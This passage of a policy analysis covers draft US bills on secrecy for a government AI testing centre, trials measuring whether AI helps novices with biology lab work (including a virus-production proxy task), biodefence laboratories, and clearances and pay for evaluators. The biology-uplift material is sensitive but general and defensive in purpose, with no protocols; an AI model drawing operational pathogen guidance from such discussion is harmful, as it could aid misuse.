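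The drafters could fix this by extending access to agencies and contractors that take part in a test and binding them to the same secrecy. H.R. 9363 has the opposite weakness because it places no limit on access within government and lets the director share information with similar institutes in friendly countries, such as the UK. It forbids publication without consent but doesn't require the developer's permission for this sharing.

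### How much secrecy is justified

Supporters of strong secrecy point out that developers can refuse to take part. The Supreme Court recognised in Argus Leader that assurances of privacy may persuade companies to cooperate and supply information the government needs. Companies in other industries make the same argument. In November 2026, 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend the protections of the 2015 cybersecurity law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). A stopgap kept those protections in force only until 11 December, and the groups wanted them to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their warning that sharing could suffer without the protections is weak evidence, because companies would want protection from lawsuits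 whether or not it made them share more.

Developers have already let the centre test unreleased models without any of these clauses, so they evidently found the existing protections good enough for that. But they chose what to hand over, and they may be more reluctant to give the government weights, reports of internal accidents or a full list of safeguard failures. A statute could plausibly help with these, especially the accident reports, which are the most likely to interest a regulator.

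The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't check the centre's work. If it ran a poor test or went easy on a favoured company, the public might never learn of it. The government's unpublished framework for its 2026 testing programme is already the subject of a lawsuit. Supporters answer that detailed results could help attackers, and that Congress and inspectors general can check the work in private. This is a good reason to withhold nerve agent questions and unrepaired flaws, but not to hide which models the centre tested, for how long, or whether the developer fixed the problems the centre found. S. 3952's limit on access also makes no exception for Congress or inspectors general. H.R. 9363 would require an annual report to two committees on matters such as the centre's budget, goals and emerging AI capabilities, but not an account of each test.

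The ban on regulatory use is harder to defend. A company that discovered a serious flaw could report it to the centre and then argue that no regulator may act on the report. Supporters would say the regulator loses nothing, because the company would have kept quiet without the ban. They would add that the regulator can still demand the facts under its own powers. But the regulator has to know what to ask for, and the officials who know might be afraid that telling it would break the law.

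Aviation offers a compromise. Pilots can report mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The programme has received more than a million reports despite those exceptions. AI companies might be more cautious, because NASA can protect pilots by removing their names, and there are too few AI developers for that to work. Even so, a similar exception in H.R. 9363 would let regulators act on a model that had already caused serious harm, while still protecting routine test results.

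## Biodefence laboratories and the checking of AI biology assessments

Even with full access to a model and a contract that protects both sides, evaluators may be unable to tell whether the model's advice on biology would work. They can check an answer against textbooks, but whether someone could follow it in a laboratory depends on the person as well as the model. The US government has run biodefence laboratories for decades and could use them to test this. It has done little of this work in public, and a small non-profit ran the largest published trial.

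### Why a good written answer may not help

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people can't put all of it into words. An experienced technician can see that a flask of cells looks unhealthy, or notice that a pipette has drawn up too little liquid. Beginners usually learn these things by working next to someone experienced. A beginner who follows a model's correct description of a technique may still contaminate the flask.

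Two trials from February 2026 show how much written and practical results can differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology tests on a computer. Novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of the answers right, and those who also had AI got over 17%. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The AI group's proportion of right answers was about 3.4 times as high. On a virology test, the average score was 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it.

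The second trial put novices in a real laboratory, where those with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the difference. Experts write the questions in most biology tests and use the right technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask. A beginner is also less likely to notice when a model's answer is wrong.

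This gap matters less for people who already have laboratory skills. A trained biologist with bad intentions can do the work without help and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge, and written tests measure that kind of knowledge. A model with high scores could therefore be of real use to a few thousand specialists even if it helped most novices very little.

### Four kinds of test

Evaluators can choose between a quick test that leaves a lot of doubt and a slow one that leaves less. The times and costs below are rough estimates, since few testers publish their budgets.

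| Test | Time | Cost | What a strong result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Hours or days | Thousands of dollars, once the questions exist | The model has the knowledge |
| Expert grading of written plans | Weeks | Tens or hundreds of thousands | A specialist thinks the plan could work |
| Bench check by professionals | Weeks or months | Hundreds of thousands | The instructions work in trained hands |
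| Bench trial with novices | About a year, with planning | A million or more | The model changes what people can do, within a margin of error |

Question sets are the only kind of assessment that fits easily into a week of access before a launch. Once software can score the answers, testers can give every new model the same questions and compare it with the last one. But leading models already outperform experts on many of these tests, so testers learn little about danger from even higher scores.

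In expert grading, specialists read a plan and judge whether it would work. The plan may come from the model alone or from people using it. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of people using GPT-4, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On average, the biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Two years later, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with the model earned 64% of the marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though even the best plan had faults that would have made it fail.

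Graders can be wrong, because even experienced scientists write procedures that fail on the first attempt. In a bench check, professionals carry out the instructions to see whether they work. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a variation on this with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method for copying DNA, the laboratory tried them, and the model used the results to suggest more. This tests whether a model's ideas are good, but it can't measure how much the model would help a beginner, because the professionals supply the manual skill.

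Only a trial in which people do the laboratory work measures that directly. Organisers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group access to AI, and count how many in each group succeed. No public trial appears to have done this with trained biologists, although they are probably closer than novices to being able to cause serious harm.

### The laboratories government already had

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define four biosafety levels in a joint manual. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and the rooms look much like school laboratories. Level 2 is for microbes that can cause disease but don't usually spread through the air in a laboratory. Staff restrict entry and use ventilated cabinets for work that could create a spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when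 inhaled, so fans keep air flowing from the corridor into the room. Level 4 is for deadly microbes for which there may be no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

The military, the Department of Homeland Security and the national laboratories all had high-containment facilities before anyone considered testing AI in them.

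| Laboratory | Owner | Highest level | Usual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), Maryland | Army | 4 | Vaccines, treatments and diagnosis |
| National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), Maryland | Homeland Security | 4 | Studying biological threats and analysing evidence from attacks |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Army | 3 | Testing detectors and protective equipment |
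| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | Energy | 3 | Detecting and studying pathogens |

NBACC is probably the most useful of these for AI testing. Its scientists already study how hard it would be for someone to make and use a biological weapon, and they can discuss their findings in classified rooms. Homeland Security is a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce, so the NIST centre has a way to ask for NBACC's help. CDC and NIH also have level 4 laboratories, but those mainly serve public health and medical research.

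The CDC and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of several dozen dangerous microbes and toxins, called select agents. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and inspectors visit it. Everyone with access needs approval based on an FBI background check, and must renew that approval every few years. For the most dangerous agents on the list, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is reliable and keep monitoring them for signs of trouble. This approval is separate from a security clearance, so a scientist approved to handle a pathogen may still lack the clearance to read a classified report about it.

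Congress tightened these rules after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at USAMRIID, though a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence was not conclusive on its own. If the FBI was right, an expert with years of training carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history, which is a reason to study experts as well as novices.

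High-containment laboratories can also close without much warning. In summer 2019 the CDC stopped USAMRIID's work with select agents, partly because of problems with its wastewater treatment. Full operations resumed about eight months later. An AI evaluator who depended on one such laboratory could miss several generations of models in that time.

### Why researchers use harmless stand-ins

No responsible laboratory would test whether AI helps novices make a dangerous pathogen by letting some of them try, because a successful attempt would produce both the pathogen and a person who knew how to make it.

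Running the trial in a level 3 laboratory would also distort its results, because volunteers would need long training and supervised practice before they could work there safely. By then they would no longer be novices, and they would have learned many of the skills the trial was meant to measure.

Other governments might object as well. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work for protective purposes, but a state laboratory that taught beginners to make weapons agents would have trouble persuading foreign inspectors or diplomats that its purpose was defensive. The results would also be hard to publish, so outside scientists could not check them.

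Researchers therefore choose harmless materials that require similar skills. Volunteers can then do the work in an ordinary level 1 or level 2 room with only basic safety training. However, the harmless task may be easier than the dangerous one, or leave out the step at which most people would fail. Specialists who have handled the real agent can best judge whether it does, and many of them work in the biodefence laboratories. They could compare the two tasks in a classified report, and no novice would need to enter the laboratory.

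### OpenAI and Los Alamos

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of AI in a working laboratory. Los Alamos said earlier studies had used written tasks and text-only models. The new study would test GPT-4o, which could also process images and speech, so a volunteer might show it a dish or ask a question aloud with both hands busy. OpenAI said a new AI risk assessment group at Los Alamos would lead the work.

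The partners planned to test people with different levels of skill. Los Alamos spoke of testing how well experts could carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure, while Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described an initial experiment with people who might have no skill in molecular biology.

A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory described the part with beginners in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). AI guided the beginners as they learned to alter harmless bacteria to produce insulin. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues published the full account, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, in December 2025. The participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Some had a reasoning model, and the others had only the internet. A chemical analysis showed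 whether their bacteria had made the right product.

The results favoured the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Hong and colleagues class this among pilot studies with no more than ten participants, and a study that small could hardly have produced a significant result. If there were five people in each group, the AI group would have needed at least four more successes than the other group, for example five against one, to meet the usual standard for significance. Even if a model doubled people's chances of success, a study of that size would usually not detect the effect.

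Los Alamos National Laboratory nevertheless wrote that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". That fairly describes what the staff saw individual people do with the model, but it doesn't estimate how much AI helps. The pilot was more useful as practice, because the laboratory learned how to recruit volunteers, write a safe task and get an ethics board to approve it. But the paper came out 17 months after the announcement, and by then the model the partners had named at the start was well out of date.

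### The British institute's laboratory work

The British institute has concentrated on tests that fall between question sets and large bench trials. In its December 2025 trends report, it found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. It also checked in a wet lab that such plans could work, which shows that the graders weren't simply rewarding plans that sounded scientific.

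The institute gave much less detail than the American trials about how much models help non-experts with the laboratory work itself. Its findings on written plans are consistent with a disappointing result in the laboratory, because someone can write a good plan and then fail to carry it out.

The institute can access high-containment work through its partner, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down. The planned AI Biosecurity Lab could eventually give Britain a facility built for these tests.

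### A trial with 153 novices

The largest bench trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. They attended 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Active Site blocked AI tools on the other group's devices and network. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before the assignment, so that the groups would start equal.

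The volunteers had five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used low-risk materials and a virus that can't reproduce by itself. They got a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them useless, and had to work out the methods themselves. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard.

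The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so, and five without it. The results for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
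| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

AI seems to have helped most with the cells, where people who used it also succeeded about six days earlier on average. AI was least useful for assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

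Over the eight weeks, volunteers with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing how to do something. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so they never used one to examine their cells.

### Working out the uplift and its margin of error

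The uplift on the main measure is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

4 ÷ 77 = 5.2%

5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%

5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

There were so few successes that one person's performance could change the result. In the observed data, people with AI were about a fifth less likely to succeed, but two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18, which would look like a modest benefit.

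Statisticians express this doubt as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For a ratio, a simple version starts with the standard error of its logarithm:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Multiplying 0.65 by 1.96 gives 1.28, and raising the constant *e* to that power gives about 3.6. The interval therefore runs from 0.79 ÷ 3.6 to 0.79 × 3.6, or about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is thus compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

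Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 4 and the 5 in the formula. Enrolling 153 people did little to reduce it because only nine succeeded. In the cell task, 53 people with AI and 42 without it succeeded. The same calculation gives an uplift of 1.25 for that task, with a much narrower interval of about 0.97 to 1.60. AI probably helped there, though the data don't quite rule out no effect. The benefit was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the team tested several tasks, and one was fairly likely to show a benefit by chance.

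The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters had guessed 12% and 27%. Since far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a new trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

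Active Site explains the low total by saying that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, which is true only if success at one task is independent of success at the others. Multiplying the rates in the table gives about 1% for the internet group and 2% for the AI group, or one or two people in each. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group actually completed all three, so people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. The main result therefore depended heavily on which group a handful of talented beginners happened to join.

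Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results favour AI more clearly than the main measure does. But the team chose the combined analysis after the trial, and the steps aren't independent, since anyone who gets ahead early will also be ahead at the next few steps.

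The models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners some help but did not turn many of them into competent virologists. The figure of 2.62 is not a safe upper limit for an attacker. The volunteers didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home. Someone with a year and a strong motive might get much more out of the same model. The companies have also since replaced every model in the trial.

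### What trials like this cost

Volunteers attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours of laboratory work in total. At an illustrative $25 an hour, their pay alone would have come to about $570,000. Active Site also needed staff, equipment, supplies, insurance and volunteers who could give up eight weeks of their summer. At the same rate, pay for a trial with 500 people would cost around $1.9 million, nearly a fifth of the $10 million that Congress gave the NIST centre for 2026.

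No agency could run a bench trial for every model. A more realistic plan is to run one every year or so and use it to find out which cheap tests predict success in the laboratory. If people helped by models with high scores on a certain question set did no better at the bench, evaluators could give that score less weight. They could then use the more predictive tests in the short time they have before a launch.

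This would work only if the tasks and scoring stayed the same from year to year. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. Their recommendations include standard task libraries and version tracking for the test equipment and software. Two of the researchers behind the Active Site trial co-wrote the paper, so the advice reflects some recent experience with how these studies go wrong.

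### The draft guidance of November 2026

Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" means. Some use the word for any improvement in what people can do with AI, others use it only for help in causing serious harm, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. A government that compared two reports on uplift could be comparing different things.

On 24 November 2026 the NIST centre published a first public draft of its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The centre will take comments until 22 February 2027. The final version will be voluntary, but agencies could require it in contracts, and journals or funders could adopt it.

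Executive Order 14434 instructed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The definition in NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) is Congress's definition of AI with one word changed, so the guidance covers ordinary AI systems, including those already on sale. The same order is why the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

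The draft's title doesn't mention biology or weapons. When NIST described the centre's work before the change of name, it listed uplift studies that measure "AI-driven productivity across a range of tasks". Someone studying whether AI helps accountants work faster has many of the same problems as Active Site, such as choosing a fair comparison group and recruiting enough people.

An employer mainly wants to know how much AI helps the average worker, but when the skill is dangerous, a security agency cares about the few people who come closest to succeeding. A trial can show a small average effect even when AI helps those few people a great deal. A security study also has to justify its choice of harmless stand-in and state whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards. General guidance would be a good start for these studies, but it wouldn't tell an agency what a result with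 bacteria or a harmless virus implies about a weapon.

### Which studies government ran, funded or only read

The Los Alamos pilot is the clearest case of a US government laboratory running its own bench study. Taxpayers funded it through a programme that lets the laboratory spend part of its budget on research it chooses, and OpenAI contributed models and technical advice. The British institute also used public money to run or commission its studies.

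The Active Site trial was private, with funding from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum. All three companies that made the models helped to found the Forum. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the team limited the scope for bias by registering its main measure and analysis before anyone knew which group was which. Some of the advisers came from government. NIST was not involved, but the statistician used its public random number service to assign people to groups.

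OpenAI's work with Red Queen Bio and Anthropic's trials with biologists were company projects. Government seems only to have read about them, though officials may have seen more than the public did. The NIST centre has published no laboratory trial, and DualChem, its benchmark with Scale AI, covers chemistry.

The centre could do more within its duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes it responsible for working on tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, which own the laboratories in the table above. The centre could pay for a larger version of the Active Site trial in an ordinary level 2 laboratory and ask NBACC's scientists to judge, in a classified report, how far success at those tasks would indicate success with a real pathogen.

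## Security clearances and technical hiring

The scientists at the biodefence laboratories already have security clearances. An engineer who joins the NIST centre from a university or an AI company probably doesn't, and can't work on a classified test until officials have investigated them. For a Top Secret clearance, that took about five months on average in early 2026. The government also can't clear most foreign citizens, and it pays much less than AI companies do.

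### From job offer to classified test

To get a clearance, a person needs an agency, or a company with classified work, to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The Department of Energy's clearance order, *Personnel Security* (2022), forbids staff from requesting clearances to build up a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for unspecified classified work. A manager there couldn't request clearances for 20 AI engineers this year in case a dangerous model appeared next year.

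The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators then check records and interview people who know the candidate. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does more of these investigations than any other agency and handles 85% of federal clearance decisions (DCSA, 2025). Its adjudicators decide each case by weighing the findings against national guidelines.

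The director of the Defense Department's appeals office said in March 2026 that 98% of security clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where government and industry discuss how to handle secrets. That figure leaves out people who never apply because they expect a refusal or don't want to wait.

Once cleared, an evaluator signs a nondisclosure agreement. To see intelligence material, the evaluator must also be nominated and briefed. Industry members of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) complained that the military departments had left problems with this step unsolved for more than a year. An Air Force pilot program cut the processing time by 60% to 80%, so much of the delay seems to be administrative.

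### Q, L and Top Secret clearances

The Department of Energy has its own clearances, called Q and L, because ordinary ones don't cover Restricted Data.

| Clearance | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Up to Secret | None |
| Top Secret | Up to Top Secret | None |
| L | Up to Secret | Confidential only |
| Q | Up to Top Secret | All levels |

A National Security Agency hacker with a Top Secret clearance therefore can't automatically use the cloud that NNSA opened in June 2026 for Secret Restricted Data, and neither can a laboratory employee with an L clearance.

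Agencies normally have to accept each other's investigations and decisions, a practice called reciprocity. The Department of Energy gives its security offices five working days to decide whether to accept another agency's clearance, not counting time spent obtaining the investigation file or making extra checks. In ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Security Clearance Reciprocity* (2020), a security officer wrote that converting a Top Secret clearance into a Q usually took one to three months. This is one person's experience from some years ago, but it is probably a better guide for planning than the five-day rule.

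A NIST employee who joins a task force at the Department of Energy also needs a programme office there to sponsor them. The office must renew its request every year, and the department can end the employee's access without an appeal. NIST can therefore clear an engineer to Top Secret and still be unable to assign them to a nuclear test.

The department has quicker routes for short visits. It can let suitably cleared staff from another agency see Restricted Data at one of its sites without granting them a Q clearance. It can also give a specialist from another agency one-time access for up to a year, which would suit an AI expert needed for one urgent test. One-time access can't be used to fill a job that would normally require a clearance.

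### The latest processing times

The official averages differ partly because they cover different groups and leave out different cases.

| Group | Period | Average | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk posts across government, including Top Secret | January to March 2026 | 148 days | Fastest 90% |
| The same posts | April to June 2026 | 146 days (projected) | Fastest 90% |
| Defence contractors, Top Secret | Reported in September 2026 | 243 days | All |
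| Defence contractors, Secret | Reported in September 2026 | 197 days | All |
| Department of Energy, first clearance at the Secret level | January to March 2025 | 96 days | Not stated |

The figures for high-risk posts come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting, wants to reach 75 days. The average was 205 days in the last quarter of 2025 and fell in early 2026. The contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, and the Energy Department figure comes from its *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

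Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases matters a lot for AI evaluators. A team of 20 can expect two of its members to fall into that tenth, and a researcher with foreign relatives and a career in several countries is more likely than most to be one of them. Investigators took an average of 97 days on a contractor's Top Secret case, and adjudicators then took another 126, so hiring more investigators would shorten less than half of the wait.

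Long-term comparisons of clearance times are unreliable. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that much of the data agencies published from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. The recent improvement may not last, because DCSA's backlog of pending investigations is growing. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that it rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the middle of the year.

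Agencies can let most new staff start work after a preliminary check, while they wait for a full clearance. For high-risk posts, that check took an average of 24 days in the spring of 2026. An engineer could spend the following months building test software and prompting models on unclassified systems, but would normally not see classified material.

### How many of 20 evaluators can work

Suppose that a centre has 20 evaluators who all need Top Secret clearances, and that a quarter of them leave each year. Suppose also that the centre fills each vacancy immediately with someone who has no clearance. At the government's 148-day average, the number waiting at any moment is:

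20 × 0.25 × 148 ÷ 365 ≈ 2

The other 18 can work on classified tests. The table shows the same calculation for other processing times and turnover rates. The last row uses assumed times of 90 days for the centre to fill a post, 243 days for the clearance (the contractors' figure), and another 60 days for admission to a particular programme.

| Time before a replacement can work | 15% leave each year | 25% leave | 40% leave |
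|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days (the official target) | 19.4 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| 148 days | 18.8 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| 243 days | 18.0 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| 393 days, with recruitment and admission | 16.8 | 14.6 | 11.4 |

An established team can evidently cope with the clearance delay if most of its members stay. Fast processing matters much more to a team that loses 40% of its staff each year, and AI companies' pay makes high turnover plausible.

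The averages also don't show shortages of rare skills. Suppose only two of the 20 know virology. With 18 people usable on average, each post has a one in ten chance of having no usable person in it, so the centre would be short of at least one virologist about 19% of the time. In the slowest case with 25% turnover, that figure rises to 47%, and the centre would have no usable virologist about 7% of the time.

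A new team is in a far worse position, because all 20 people start without clearances. For the first few months the centre would have computers, secure rooms and perhaps a model, but almost nobody who could use them together. The cybersecurity agency CISA had a similar problem on a larger scale in September 2026, with roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances while it rebuilt after the previous year's staff cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

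### The bar on foreign citizens

Only American citizens can get a security clearance, which excludes a large part of the AI field. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and about 37% in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to citizenship, because many immigrants later become Americans. Naturalised citizens can hold clearances, but permanent residents usually have to wait five years before they can apply for citizenship.

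The exception for foreigners is narrow. The Department of Energy can grant limited access to a foreigner with unusual skills that it urgently needs, if no qualified citizen is available. A senior official has to approve the request, and investigators make the same checks as for a Top Secret clearance. The person can see only information that the United States could release to their own country, so a Chinese citizen would see practically nothing, though a Canadian might see something useful. Under the rules for contractors' staff, this access generally excludes Top Secret information and Restricted Data.

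Annual spending laws separately ban employing most foreigners, even for unclassified work. H.R. 9363 would provide a partial way round this ban by allowing staff exchanges with similar institutes in other countries, except foreign adversaries. A British evaluator could then spend a year at the centre, and might see some secrets under agreements between the two governments, but not those reserved for Americans.

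The case for barring foreign nationals from clearances is strong when the secret is a weapon design, since a foreign government can put pressure on a researcher's family at home. The case is much weaker for an engineer who writes software to run thousands of hacking tasks. A centre that required clearances for every post would lose foreign engineers like this without protecting any secrets.

### What government can pay

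Most evaluators would earn less than the ordinary federal pay ceiling, which applies to senior staff in expensive cities. The table lists 2026 federal pay beside pay at other employers.

| Employer or rule | Salary |
|---|---|
| British institute, most research posts | About $85,000 to $190,000 |
| Ordinary federal ceiling | About $197,000 |
| Federal ceiling for critical posts, with special approval | About $253,000 |
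| Special experts under H.R. 9363 | Up to about $290,000 |
| Research engineers at leading AI companies | Often $300,000 to more than $400,000, plus shares |

The company figures are typical of the base salaries that OpenAI and Anthropic advertised in 2025. California law requires large employers to include a pay range in job adverts, so the adverts are better evidence of pay than rumours about a few star researchers. Employees can also receive shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

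The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff with a top salary slightly below the ordinary American government pay ceiling. The ceiling therefore can't fully explain a shortage of evaluators in Washington, although London has fewer employers who pay Californian salaries. A larger budget would probably help the NIST centre more than a higher ceiling, because the ceiling affects only a few senior people, while the budget determines how many people the centre can hire.

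### Faster hiring and temporary exchanges

Federal hiring is slow partly because managers have to rate and rank applicants under detailed rules, including a preference for military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip those steps for jobs that are hard to fill. The government's personnel office approved it for several AI-related jobs in December 2023. Direct hiring can let an agency make an offer in weeks, but it doesn't change the salary or shorten the clearance process.

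Temporary exchanges with universities let well-paid academics work for an agency without taking a pay cut. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a professor can work for an agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, while the university keeps paying their salary. The agency can reimburse the university for some or all of it. These exchanges suit unclassified research better than classified testing. A professor who waited 148 days for a clearance would lose a fifth of a two-year assignment, and one who waited 243 days would lose a third.

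The Department of Energy withdraws a clearance when the holder no longer needs access, so clearances don't last long after such an assignment. But it can restore one within two years without a full new investigation if the old investigation is recent enough and nothing worrying has happened since. A centre could therefore invite former evaluators back for particular tests, provided it had a specific job for each of them.

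### The hiring clauses in the bills

In 2022 Congress let NIST appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" without following the usual rules on hiring and pay. The authority covers all of NIST, not only its AI centre, and lapses in August 2027. Section 302 of S. 3952 would raise the limit to 30 and extend the authority to 30 December 2035.

H.R. 9363 would give the centre 15 such experts. The House Science Committee text ties the cap on their basic pay to the vice president's salary. That salary is officially about $290,000, though a long-running freeze has held the vice president's actual pay to about $235,000. If the centre paid all 15 experts the higher sum, it would spend $4.35 million a year on their salaries, more than a fifth of the $20 million the bill authorises.

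The clause limits the centre to 15 people appointed "under this subsection", but that subsection also contains the general power to appoint the centre's staff. Read literally, the clause limits the whole centre to 15 employees, which is a drafting flaw. A court would probably apply the limit only to the special experts, and Congress could remove the doubt by changing one word.

Another provision overrides any law on the "appointment, number, classification, or compensation" of employees. A lawyer might argue that this would let the centre hire foreign citizens as special experts, because the ban in spending laws concerns their pay. But the bill doesn't mention citizenship, and a later spending act could restore the ban. Even if hired, foreign citizens would still be unable to get clearances.

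Section 303 of S. 3952 could make it harder to borrow staff. Before a "temporary fellow" does any AI work under the bill, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow won't perform functions reserved for government officials, such as deciding policy. The agency would then have 30 days to send copies of the certification to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees. An inspector general would check every year who was paying each fellow and what work the fellow did.

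The U.S. Senate text defines a temporary fellow as anyone working for the agency who isn't a federal employee. These checks make sense for a company employee on loan to the agency that tests the company's model, but the definition also includes nearly all the national laboratories' scientists. Each Los Alamos physicist who joined the testbed programme might therefore need a personal certificate from a cabinet secretary, which would slow the staff-sharing that the rest of the bill encourages.

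### Staff cuts and rebuilding at NIST

In February 2025, NIST staff feared the dismissal of probationary employees, most of whom had been hired within the previous year or two. The AI institute was particularly vulnerable because it had existed for only 15 months. NIST eventually lost 700 or more positions, roughly a fifth of its federal workforce. Many people left voluntarily under the government's offers to resign or retire early. The number of departing staff who worked on AI isn't public.

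The administration requested 34 additional posts for the centre in fiscal 2027, a large increase for a small office but less than a twentieth of NIST's total staff losses. If all 34 people needed Top Secret clearances and none already had one, their waits of 148 days each would add up to about 14 person-years. NIST could shorten this by recruiting cleared people from other agencies. However, those people often have experience in intelligence or defence but little with frontier models, so the centre might need the time it saved to train them.

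The cuts may also have made recruitment harder in a way that a pay rise wouldn't fix. People who leave AI companies for the government accept lower pay in exchange for interesting work and, traditionally, job security, which candidates had good reason to doubt after 2025.

### Company staff, laboratory staff or a divided team

An alternative is to give security clearances to engineers who already work for the developers. They know how to get the best performance from their companies' models, and the companies pay their salaries. They could also read classified findings and fix the safeguards concerned.

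The company first needs approval to handle classified information, a process that includes examining its foreign ownership and influence. Industry members of NISPPAC said that one broad question on the form, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal work to answer. An AI company with customers and investors around the world would have a lot to report. The same members said the wait for accreditation of a secure facility is 12 to 18 months. A pilot programme lets small contractors and universities use another company's classified systems instead of building their own.

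A more serious objection is that company staff are not independent. A developer's engineer who helped run a test would see the government's questions and could, even unintentionally, help train the next model to pass the test. Company staff are well suited to setting up a model and fixing its safeguards, but government should keep them away from the secret questions and the marking wherever it can.

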